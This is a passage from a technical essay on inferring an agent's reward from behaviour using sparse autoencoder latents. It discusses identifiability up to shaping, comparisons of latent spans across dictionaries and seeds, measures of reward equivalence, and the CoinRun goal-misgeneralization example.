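Cao and colleagues also identify rewards without restricting them to features, by observing one agent, or two agents with the same reward, in two environments. Each environment has its own shaping space. If the two spaces share only the constants, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this condition by checking whether the two shaping matrices, placed side by side, have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number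 of states. In all 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35.

In realistic environments, behaviour may not identify the reward even up to a constant. The same paper tests a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The model has 400 states, which combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity. Productivity fluctuates regardless of what the firm does. The firm therefore receives any reward that depends on productivity alone whatever it chooses, and no number of observed firms can reveal that reward. With two firms facing different volatility, the rank was 552, but identification up to a constant required 799.

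The result changes when the features are the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The test now has 803 unknowns, made up of three weights and 400 values for each of the two firms. The rank was also 803, so behaviour identified the reward exactly.

However, the margin looks thin. In the model's equations, next period's capital is the sum of the second and third features, and current capital is a multiple of the second. If capital is the potential, the shaping function is current capital minus γ times next period's capital, which is a weighted sum of these two features. Both firms have the same shaping function if they share a discount factor, since they differ only in how productivity fluctuates. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 10% depreciation, for instance, the weights 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would explain both firms' behaviour as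 well as the true weights do, although they make investment look almost twice as costly. The rank can reach 803 only if the computed version departs from these equations, presumably because it confines capital to 20 levels.

Passing the rank test is therefore weak evidence when the span comes close to the shaping space, because small errors in the estimated policy can then produce large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about their two-environment result, whose stability depends on how strongly the linear system magnifies errors. An investigator should measure the smallest angle between the span and the shaping space, as well as check whether they meet. That angle is also a property of the span, so it is the same for every basis.

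### Agents that do not randomise

The identification results above rely on action probabilities, but an agent without the entropy bonus may act deterministically. In the two-state world, such an agent goes to state 1 every time if the weight on "in state 1" is positive, whether the weight is 0.01 or 100, so its behaviour reveals only the weight's sign.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe a line of work that estimates the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the observed policy optimal, instead of choosing one reward. They prove that this becomes impractical in large problems because the number of observations of the expert must grow at least in proportion to the number of states, even when both the rewards and the dynamics are linear in known features.

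Linear features can also shrink the feasible set too far. Suppose an agent in the two-state world always moves, and the only feature is "in state 1". A positive weight would make it better to stay in state 1, and a negative weight would make it better to stay in state 0. The only weight consistent with constant movement is therefore zero, under which every policy is optimal. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a feasible set can shrink to the zero reward in this way. This result is a reason to suspect the features. In this example, adding the feature "moves" would allow a nonzero reward to explain the behaviour.

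Two investigators with the same span still obtain the same feasible set, because its definition doesn't depend on a basis. But the set contains more than one reward, and passing the rank condition no longer narrows it to one, so the fitting method determines which reward each investigator gets.

When an agent randomises without an entropy bonus, identification up to shaping still holds if the penalty on its policy keeps every action's probability above zero, as entropy does. The multiple-experts paper claims that its results extend to any strongly convex penalty, but an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that strong convexity alone is not enough. An agent chooses once between actions with rewards 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, it takes the better action 88% of the time, and the difference of 2 can be recovered from the odds. If the agent instead maximises reward minus half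 the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also a strongly convex penalty, it takes the better action every time, and any difference of 1 or more would produce the same behaviour.

### Predicting behaviour under new dynamics

Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only under the dynamics used to compute E[η(s′)]. In the two-state world, an agent that values being in state 1 and an agent that values heading for state 1 initially behave the same way. If the action "move" stops working from state 0, the first agent has no reason to prefer either action there and chooses "move" 50% of the time. The second still chooses it 71% of the time, although the action does nothing.

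Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this holds in general. For entropy-regularised agents, every reward that fits the old behaviour gives the right policy under all dynamics close to the old ones, and under any setting of the safety constraints, if and only if the data fix the reward up to a constant. Any neighbourhood of the old dynamics, however small, contains two sets of dynamics whose shaping spaces share only the constants. A reward that is wrong by more than a constant therefore gives a wrong policy for at least one of them, though the error may be slight when the change in dynamics is slight. An investigator who places no restriction on the reward therefore can never have this guarantee from one environment with more than one state.

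A reward can also depend on the state the agent actually reaches. Cao and colleagues cite an older result that shaping of this kind preserves the best policies in every environment, because the potential is evaluated on the real next state. In the example, a feature that recorded arrival in state 1 would drop to zero when "move" stopped working, and the two agents would again behave alike. The problem arises when a feature represents an action's expected result and keeps its old value after the actual result changes. A latent that encodes the agent's expectations could do this if the agent has not yet learned about the change.

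Predicting behaviour in one new environment requires less than identifying the reward. The span may contain shaping functions for the old dynamics as long as they are also shaping functions for the new dynamics. This too is a condition on the span alone. In the economic model, the behaviour of the two firms, with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, did not identify the unrestricted reward, but *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that every reward consistent with both firms predicts the behaviour of a third with a volatility of 0.6. In a grid world with a random wind, four experts under different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under other distributions, although they did not identify the reward.

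Even when these results guarantee a unique fit, the fitted reward can be wrong if the span lacks the true reward. Suppose that the agent in the two-state world values heading for state 1 at 0.9, and that an investigator's only feature is "in state 1". The rank condition holds, and a weight of exactly 1 is the only one that reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly. In a new environment, however, the fitted reward predicts a 50% chance of an action that the agent will take 71% of the time. A second investigator, whose only feature is "heads for state 1", also gets a unique and perfect fit, but predicts the new behaviour correctly. The two investigators get different rewards because their spans differ, and the agent's behaviour in the original environment gives them no reason to prefer either one.

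## Whether two sparse autoencoders have the same span

Premise 2 requires two dictionaries to have the same latent span. In the two-state world, the investigators' spans could be compared by listing the feature values, but nobody can list the values of 16,384 latents on every possible text. Most published comparisons of sparse autoencoders use decoder vectors instead, and agreement between decoder vectors is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal latent spans.

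### Rewards linear in activations and rewards linear in latents

Suppose an agent's reward is linear in the activation vector h of its network, so that r = v·h for some fixed vector v. Write dᵢ for the decoder vector of latent i, c for the decoder bias and e for the reconstruction error. Then, as when Beigi and colleagues divided their reward among latents,

v·h = Σᵢ (v·dᵢ)zᵢ + v·c + v·e.

If a dictionary reconstructs h with zero error, the reward is a weighted sum of its latents plus a constant, whatever those latents are. Beigi and colleagues would therefore get the same total from a different autoencoder, apart from the error term.

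An investigator who fits the weights on the latents freely can also get rewards that are not linear in h. In GPT-2 small, h has 768 coordinates, so the rewards linear in h, together with the constants, form a 769-dimensional space. The span of 16,384 latents and a constant can have 16,385 dimensions. If two dictionaries both reconstruct h perfectly, their spans share those 769 dimensions but may differ in up to 15,616 others.

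The problem already appears when h is a single number x. Let dictionary P have the latents ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let dictionary Q have ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x). Both reconstruct x exactly:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),
x = 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

The constant in the second line is the decoder bias. Adding a constant to a reward never changes the policy, so we can include one in both spans. Every function in P's span consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0, while those in Q's span meet at x = 1. A function in both spans can't bend anywhere, so the two spans share only the functions a + bx. P's latents sum to |x|, which is not in Q's span, and Q's latents sum to |x − 1|, which is not in P's span.

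Suppose an agent chooses among four responses, with x equal to −1, 0, 1 and 2. Its reward is −|x| and λ = 1, so it picks them 20%, 53%, 20% and 7% of the time. An investigator using P recovers this reward up to a constant. The maximum likelihood fit with Q predicts 31%, 31%, 31% and 7%, which describes an agent that dislikes the last response and is indifferent among the others. More observations would not fix this, and the investigators could not detect the problem from reconstruction error, because both autoencoders have none.

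Pairs of latents like P's do occur in trained autoencoders. A ReLU latent is never negative, so a single one cannot follow a quantity that takes both signs. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks trained to solve physical equations. They predicted a physical quantity from two latents, one correlated with it positively and one negatively, and the share of variance explained was on average 0.09 higher than with one latent.

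### What decoder vectors can hide

The dictionaries P and Q both have decoder vectors 1 and −1 and encoder weights 1 and −1. They differ only in their encoder biases, so a researcher who compared the directions of their encoder and decoder vectors would report a perfect match.

Two sparse autoencoders without biases can also have different latent spans. Suppose the activations fill a plane with coordinates h₁ and h₂. The latents ReLU(h₁), ReLU(−h₁), ReLU(h₂) and ReLU(−h₂) reconstruct every point exactly, and so do the four latents obtained by turning the axes through 45 degrees. Both dictionaries have the same decoder span and typically use two active latents per input. However, |h₁| lies only in the original latent span, because functions in the turned span can bend only along the diagonals. Turning the axes changes the basis of the plane, but the ReLU acts after the turn, so no invertible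 matrix relates the two sets of latents and the span theorem does not apply.

Comparing complete decoder spans is even less informative. Thousands of decoder vectors will usually span all 768 dimensions of activation space, and any two dictionaries that do so have the same span.

Decoder vectors can also differ when the latent spans are equal. Peng and colleagues consider a child latent z₂ that is active only when its parent z₁ is, as a latent for John Coltrane might be active only when one for jazz is. For any λ ≥ 0 (here just a number, unrelated to the agent's entropy bonus),

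z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁),

where a₁ and a₂ are the decoder vectors. The right-hand side is a second dictionary with the same reconstruction, and its latents fire on exactly the same inputs. Its latents are z₁ + λz₂ and z₂, which have the same span as z₁ and z₂. But if a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and λ = 2, the cosine of the angle between the two versions of the child's decoder vector is only 0.45. Researchers commonly require a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match, so they would count the child as missing from the other dictionary.

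### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any decoder vector from that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own decoder vector. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. A separate comparison across layers found 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size. All the runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights, so two investigators who also collected their own training data might agree less.

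Other networks and criteria give very different figures. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK autoencoders with three seeds on layer 3 of the small language model Pythia-70M, with and without a penalty on the squared encoder and decoder weights. They called a latent shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of a single latent in the other run. Patil and colleagues matched the 512 latents of their physics autoencoders one to one across three seeds and found that the matched decoder vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.33 to 0.37.

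| Study | Autoencoders | Criterion | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK, GPT-2 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of runs | about 52% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | TopK, Pythia-70M | decoder cosine above 0.7 | under 10% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | TopK, Pythia-70M | encoder and decoder both match | under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | the same, with weight penalty | encoder and decoder both match | about 35% of live latents |
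| Patil and colleagues | ReLU, physics networks | decoder cosine above 0.7 | 1–2% |

The weight penalty increased agreement partly by making the dictionaries smaller. With K = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents in the penalised dictionary stayed alive. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary of about that size would learn similar features. But an investigator fitting rewards can express fewer of them with a smaller dictionary.

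Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. In the GPT-2 experiments, ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. JumpReLU autoencoders, which set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, did better on this trade-off. One explained 90% of the variance with 4% unstable latents, while a TopK autoencoder that explained as much had 12%. Longer training did not remove the instability, and the unstable share for TopK levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

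#### Unstable latents in a shared region

The span argument might still work if the unstable latents of one run were weighted sums of those of another. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found is geometric evidence for this, because its main directions are nearly the same in every run. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors also worked about equally well on another.

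Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the region is large. An effective rank of 59–65% corresponds to roughly 450–500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and any two 480-dimensional subspaces of that space share at least 192 dimensions. The close match between the main directions is therefore better evidence than the existence of overlap.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They placed 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and the other 20 lying in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of a few features. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time, although the learned directions overlapped across runs more than random ones would. The researchers conclude that lying in a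 low-dimensional region is enough to make features unstable, but they don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

This is the turned-axes example on a larger scale. If every run recovers the plane, every run can express rewards that are linear in the plane's coordinates. But the latents bend along different lines in different runs, so the geometric evidence does not show that the runs can express the same nonlinear rewards.

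Unstable latents may also contribute little to a typical reward. In GPT-2 they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones. But something rare can have a large weight in an agent's reward. If training had taught the agent to react to one particular string, the unstable latents could matter most.

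### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They classed a latent in the larger dictionary as novel if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller one, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise.

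Adding a reconstruction latent usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information. The researchers therefore replaced groups of similar latents in the smaller dictionary with their counterparts from the larger one. They added the novel latents without removing any. Both steps improved the reconstruction on average, and together they turned each dictionary into the next larger one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing part of h and may be unable to express even some rewards that are linear in h.

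In a second experiment, they trained an autoencoder on decoder vectors instead of activations. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder vectors of a larger dictionary. The reconstructions explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. For instance, a decoder vector for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions associated with scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

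The Einstein latent need not lie in the latent span of a smaller dictionary with latents for those topics. In the example with colours and shapes, the decoder vector for blue squares can be exactly the sum of those for blue and for square, but the blue-square latent is not a weighted sum of the separate latents. The latent spans would therefore differ even if a meta-autoencoder explained all the variance. The six colour and shape latents span only five dimensions, because the three colour latents add up to the same constant as the three shape latents, whereas the nine combination latents span nine.

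#### Comparisons of activations

When two latents' decoder vectors are close, they are a better guide to how similarly the latents activate. For the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues also computed the activation similarity of each pair of latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity.

Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their activations on the same texts had a correlation of at least 0.7. About 60% of the 4,096 latents in a dictionary for one text-embedding model, and 66% for another, had matches in all five larger dictionaries. These shares were somewhat lower than when latents were matched by decoder vectors. The choice of training texts made a larger difference. Between dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections, the share of latents with matching activations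 ranged from 22% to 61%.

These figures come closer to a comparison of latent spans, but they are neither upper nor lower bounds on how much two spans overlap. A correlation of 0.7 means one latent explains only 49% of the variance of the other, so two matched latents can still be quite different functions. A latent with no match may also be a weighted sum of several latents from the other autoencoder.

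One family of features in the paper illustrates the second possibility. In a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent fired on 88–100% of the words in each of four groups, beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the broadest latent fired on all the "ah" words but only 24–39% of the words in each other group, and three more latents covered most of those. With 131,072 latents, there was again a latent for all four groups, along with one for each group. A weighted sum of four latents in the 2,048-latent dictionary could still reward these words roughly as a group, even though matching latents one by one would suggest that the broad feature had disappeared. That dictionary could also give "ab" words a reward of their own, which the 512-latent dictionary probably could not.

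### Concepts that lie on curves

Colours, dates and temperatures vary continuously or in cycles, and language models often represent them along curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent such a curve. It can capture the curve, with one small, fixed group of latents reconstructing every point, or tile it, with different latents responding to different stretches.

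Suppose the network places the days of the week evenly around a circle, at (cos θ, sin θ). A dictionary with the latents 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ captures the circle. Neither latent is ever negative, and subtracting 1 from each gives the exact position. A dictionary with one latent per day tiles the circle, and it also reconstructs every day exactly if each decoder vector points to that day's position.

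The tiling dictionary can express any reward that depends on the day. The capturing dictionary can express only combinations of a constant, cos θ and sin θ, so its span has three dimensions. Its rewards must peak at one point on the circle and fall off smoothly and symmetrically on either side. If the agent values only Fridays, the best approximation in this span explains only a third of the variance in the reward, and it gives Thursday and Saturday each about three quarters of the value it gives Friday.

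According to the paper's theory, an idealised sparse encoder captures the curve if k decoder vectors span the space containing it, no two vectors in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more, and the reconstruction error is small. For a circle, k = 2, so the cosines must be below one third. A trained autoencoder's encoder may choose its latents less well than the idealised one.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance. None achieved compact capture. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as the researchers added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Many partly redundant latents covered overlapping stretches of the curve, a mixed state the researchers call dilution. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some latents that fired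 every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. A reward function fitted on only these latents could reward years ending in 4 and years in the 1980s, but not 1984 alone, for the same reason that colours and shapes cannot single out blue squares.

The researchers suggest that unstable dictionaries may be "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same curve. They are equally valid for reconstructing activations, but two tilings with different boundaries can express different rewards, as P and Q can.

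Finer tilings reduce the disagreement. If the latents' activations form overlapping triangles, their weighted sums are made of connected straight lines. When the reward's slope changes gradually, halving the width of the triangles cuts the largest error to about a quarter, so two investigators with fine but differently placed tiles can both approximate the reward closely. They will still disagree near a sudden threshold, such as a reward that applies only above 30 °C. With a finite set of values, like the seven days, the spans are equal once each dictionary has as many linearly independent latents as there are values.

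### Two networks with the same outputs

Equal spans do have a theoretical guarantee in one setting, although it concerns networks rather than autoencoders. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2020 that two networks with the same output probabilities can have representations that differ only by an invertible matrix. Their result covers networks of the form

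p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)).

In a language model, f(x) is the final activation vector for the text x, and g(y) is a fixed vector for each possible next token y. Comparing y with a reference token y₀ removes the hidden constant:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose another network, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length d, assigns the same probabilities. The right-hand sides must then agree for every token. We choose d tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and so are the differences g′(y) − g′(y₀). Solving the resulting d equations gives f(x) = Af′(x), where A is an invertible matrix. Any reward linear in f is then linear in f′, and the span theorem applies exactly.

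The guarantee doesn't extend to sparse autoencoders trained on the two networks. Every set of latents available for f is also available for f′, because the encoder can absorb A. But training minimises squared distance, and A can stretch some directions more than others. An error that adds a lot to the loss in one network may add little in the other, so training can settle on different latents. The theorem also applies only to the final representation, while most of the autoencoders above read from a middle layer.

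Real networks never have exactly equal outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that two networks can be very close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of difference between probability distributions, and still have dissimilar representations. This is possible because the equation above depends on logarithms of probabilities. If one network gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁶ and another gives it 10⁻¹², that token directly adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence, but the logarithms differ by almost 14. They also defined a stricter distance under which closeness does imply similar representations.

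### What reconstruction error leaves out

When the reconstruction is imperfect, two dictionaries can give different fits even to a reward that is linear in h, because each omits the term v·e for its own reconstruction error e. Explained variance is an average over all directions, so it doesn't limit the error for a particular v. Suppose h has two independent coordinates, with variances of 0.9 and 0.1, and a dictionary reconstructs only the first. It explains 90% of the variance but can't express a reward that depends on the second coordinate.

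The errors of real dictionaries also depend on the text. The GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure" that has no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Leask and colleagues found that the larger dictionary's mean squared reconstruction error was 2.52 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.23 on other inputs. The smaller dictionary's errors were 3.29 and 2.70, so the increase was about twice as large. They found a similar pattern on average across the 657 latents that had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. A reward that depended on such phrases would lose more accuracy with the smaller dictionary than its overall error suggests.

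Larger dictionaries reduce the problem slowly. Increasing the number of latents 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304, lowered the error only from 2.72 to 1.14. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents may lie in directions where activations vary little, which ordinary training gives little weight. They found that giving these directions more weight in the training loss could reduce instability, but made reconstruction substantially worse.

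An investigator can avoid disagreement about linear rewards by adding the coordinates of h to both dictionaries as extra features. Both spans then contain every reward of the form v·h, even those the autoencoders' own features miss. However, the coordinates are hard to describe in words, and they enlarge the span, which makes the rank condition harder to satisfy. Adding them also doesn't resolve the disagreement between P and Q about nonlinear rewards.

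### Testing the spans directly

To test premise 2, an investigator can run both autoencoders on the same inputs and use linear regression with a constant to predict each latent of one dictionary from all the latents of the other. If the predictions are perfect in both directions, the spans are equal on those inputs, and if they are perfect in only one direction, one span contains the other. For rewards on responses to prompts, the investigator should first subtract each latent's average over the responses to the same prompt, since reward terms that depend only on the prompt do not affect behaviour.

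Predicting the individual latents well isn't enough to show that the two spans are the same. The table shows, for several functions in P's span, how much of their variance Q can explain on the four responses x = −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Function in P's span | Variance explained by Q |
|---|---|
| x | 100% |
| ReLU(x) | 94% |
| ReLU(−x) | 78% |
| absolute value of x | 67% |
| absolute value of x, minus 0.4x | 44% |

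Q predicts each of P's latents better than it predicts their sum. Its errors on the two latents are identical, so they cancel in the difference, x, and add in the sum, |x|. Averaging over the latents would have given 86%, which is too high for an agent whose reward is −|x|.

Principal angles describe the worst case as well as the average. To find them, we subtract each latent's mean over the inputs, choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each set of latent values, and place them in the columns of matrices U and W. The singular values of UᵀW are the cosines of the angles. An angle of zero corresponds to a function in both spans, and an angle of 90 degrees to a function in one span that the other cannot predict at all. P and Q have angles of 0 and 48 degrees. The squared cosine of 48 degrees, about 0.44, is the last entry in the table and the lowest value for any function in P's span.

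Both tests need a lot of data. Two sets of 16,384 independent latents evaluated on 20,000 inputs must share at least 12,768 dimensions. The number of inputs should therefore be well above 32,768, and the investigator should fit the regressions on some inputs and score them on others. Even then, a rare latent that is active on 0.18% of tokens fires only about 180 times in 100,000, which is little evidence for estimating thousands of coefficients. A poor prediction on held-out inputs may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a difference between the spans.

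An investigator who already has a fitted reward can use one regression to check whether the second dictionary can express it. The regression predicts the reward's values, computed under the first dictionary, from the latents of the second. If the prediction is nearly perfect on held-out inputs, the second dictionary can express this reward there, even if the two spans differ elsewhere. The two versions of the reward may still differ on texts unlike the held-out ones.

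## When two fitted rewards count as the same goal

Two investigators who fit rewards to the same agent will rarely get identical numbers, and which differences matter depends on what they want to predict. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. A user prefers state A to B and B to C. A learned reward also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. An agent that maximises the learned reward goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

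### Grades of agreement

The table lists five ways in which two rewards can agree, from the strictest to the loosest.

| How the rewards agree | What is the same under both | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| equal on every input | everything | nothing |
| equal up to a constant | the agent's behaviour in every environment that never ends | whether an outcome has a positive or a negative reward |
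| equal up to shaping | the agent's behaviour in this environment | the rewards of particular situations, and behaviour under other dynamics |
| equal up to shaping and positive scale | which of two policies is better in this environment | how reliably the agent picks the better action |
| same best actions | what a perfect maximiser does in this environment | the ranking of everything else |

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change what an agent does if the agent can end the process. An agent that gets 1 per step and nothing after a game ends will keep the game going for as long as it can, while an agent that gets −1 per step will end it at once.

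Shaping can reverse which of two moves gets the higher reward. In the two-state world, the reward of 1 for being in state 1 gives 1 for moving from state 1 to state 0 and 0 for moving from state 0 to state 1. The equivalent reward of 0.9 for heading to state 1 gives 0 and 0.9 for the same moves. The equivalence depends on the discount factor. If γ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, an agent that values being in state 1 would go there 62% of the time instead of 71%, while an agent that values heading there would still go there 71% of the time.

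The reward's scale affects how strongly the agent favours better actions. Doubling the key-and-door reward to (2, 4, 6, 0) doesn't change which of two policies is better, but with λ = 1 the agent takes both items 86% of the time instead of 64%. An investigator who doesn't know λ can't distinguish the doubled reward with λ = 2 from the original with λ = 1.

Agreement on the best action is a much weaker condition. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 10, 0) put all four outcomes in the same order, but they rank policies differently, because a policy that randomises is a gamble over outcomes. Under the original reward, the door alone is worth 2, which is better than the 1.5 from an even gamble between both items and neither. Under the altered reward, the door alone is still worth 2, but the gamble is worth 5. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that two utility functions give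 the same preferences over all gambles if and only if they differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves the general version. Two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that preserve each action's expected reward. The last kind of change matters when the reward depends on the state the agent reaches. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding K to the reward for reaching the first state and subtracting K for the second doesn't change the action's expected reward. But if the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the same change adds 0.02K, which outweighs the rest of the reward when K is large enough. Replacing K with −K reverses the direction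 of the effect.

This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can rank policies in almost exactly opposite ways. Their theorem concerns unrestricted rewards, but a dictionary restricts which rewards are possible, and they also show that such a restriction never increases the ambiguity. If none of the dictionary's features distinguishes the two arrival states, no weighted sum of them can contain the term with K.

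### Spans depend on the inputs

All the grades depend on the set of inputs on which the rewards are compared. The key and door features have the same values on "both" and "neither", so a dictionary containing only φ₁ has the same span there as one containing only φ₂. Suppose two investigators, one with each dictionary, see the agent take both items rather than neither 95% of the time. Each fits a weight of 3, and their fitted rewards agree on the data. On all four outcomes, however, the rewards are (3, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 3, 0), which differ where the agent takes only one item.

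If the agent must then choose between the key alone and the door alone, the investigator with the key feature predicts that it takes the key 95% of the time, and the investigator with the door feature predicts 5%. The agent actually takes the key 27% of the time.

Let Φ_X contain only the rows of Φ for the inputs in a set X. If two dictionaries have equal spans on a set of inputs, they have equal spans on every subset of it, but equal spans on a subset don't imply equal spans on the whole set. If Φ_X = Φ′_X N, the matrix N converts weights for Φ into weights for Φ′ that give the same rewards on X, but may give different rewards on other inputs.

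Comparing Φ with Φ_X also distinguishes redundant features from features that coincide only in the data. In dictionary C, moving the weights along a vector g with Φg = 0 changes no reward anywhere. When φ₁ and φ₂ coincide only on X, moving weight from one to the other follows a vector g with Φ_X g = 0 but Φg ≠ 0, which changes the reward outside X by an amount the data do not determine. There are rank Φ − rank Φ_X independent directions of this kind. For dictionary A and the two observed outcomes, there is 2 − 1 = 1 such direction, (1, −1), which shifts value from the door to the key.

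In a ReLU autoencoder, a latent is rarely redundant on every possible activation vector. Each latent's output bends at the boundary in activation space where the latent switches on, so a weighted sum of other latents can match it everywhere only if one of them has the same boundary. When an investigator finds that one latent is a weighted sum of others, the relation therefore usually depends on which activation vectors occur. The weights on these latents matter if some unsampled text could produce a vector that breaks the relation. Otherwise, the redundancy is as harmless as it is in C.

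#### More latents than inputs

When a dictionary has at least as many independent latents as there are inputs, its span on those inputs contains every possible list of values. Any two such dictionaries therefore agree perfectly in sample, whatever their latents represent, and both can fit any behaviour exactly.

Randomly generated features would fit the data just as well. As a control, the investigator can refit the reward with random features, or shuffle the observed probabilities among the responses to each prompt and fit those. If the in-sample fit is equally good, the agreement between the real dictionaries is not evidence that the fitted reward captures the agent's goal.

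Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers could group learned rewards by their distance from one another when the true reward is unknown. They expect larger groups to be more likely correct, because several methods arrived at a similar result. That reasoning is sound when the methods could have disagreed. But two investigators who fit the same few thousand responses with saturated dictionaries could not have disagreed on those responses, and both fits reflect any coincidences in the sample.

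#### Latents and raw activations on new inputs

An investigator could also fit a reward that is linear in the activation vector h, without using a dictionary. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 texts, this fit can't match arbitrary values. It can still differ from a fit on latents when the texts change.

In the earlier example with dictionaries P and Q, h is a single number x. Suppose every text in the sample has x ≥ 1 and the agent's reward on these texts is x. A linear readout of h fits this reward perfectly, as do P with a weight of 1 on ReLU(x) and Q with a weight of 1 on ReLU(x − 1) and a constant of 1. The other two latents, ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − x), are zero throughout the sample, so their weights can't be estimated from the data, and most investigators would leave them at zero.

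On a new text with x = −2, the readout of h gives −2, P gives 0 and Q gives 1. The readout of h keeps falling as x falls, while P goes flat below x = 0 and Q below x = 1, where their active latents switch off. The sample gives no reason to prefer any of these predictions. A few texts with x below 1 would help distinguish the fits, which all agree when x ≥ 1.

### The CoinRun agent

In the video game CoinRun, two features coincided throughout an agent's training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, which generates levels where a character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are therefore the same event in every training level, so a dictionary with only a coin feature has the same span on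 those levels as a dictionary with only a right-hand-end feature.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still competently reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. No number of demonstrations from the training levels could have shown which of the two features should get the weight in a reward fitted to the agent's behaviour.

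Even on the new levels, counting coins could have wrongly suggested that the agent was interested in them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, but a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. The paper suggests that its small advantage may come from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

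In the new levels, the coin was no longer at the right-hand end, but the wall still was. A reward for reaching the wall would therefore explain the agent's behaviour just as well as a reward for reaching the end of the level.

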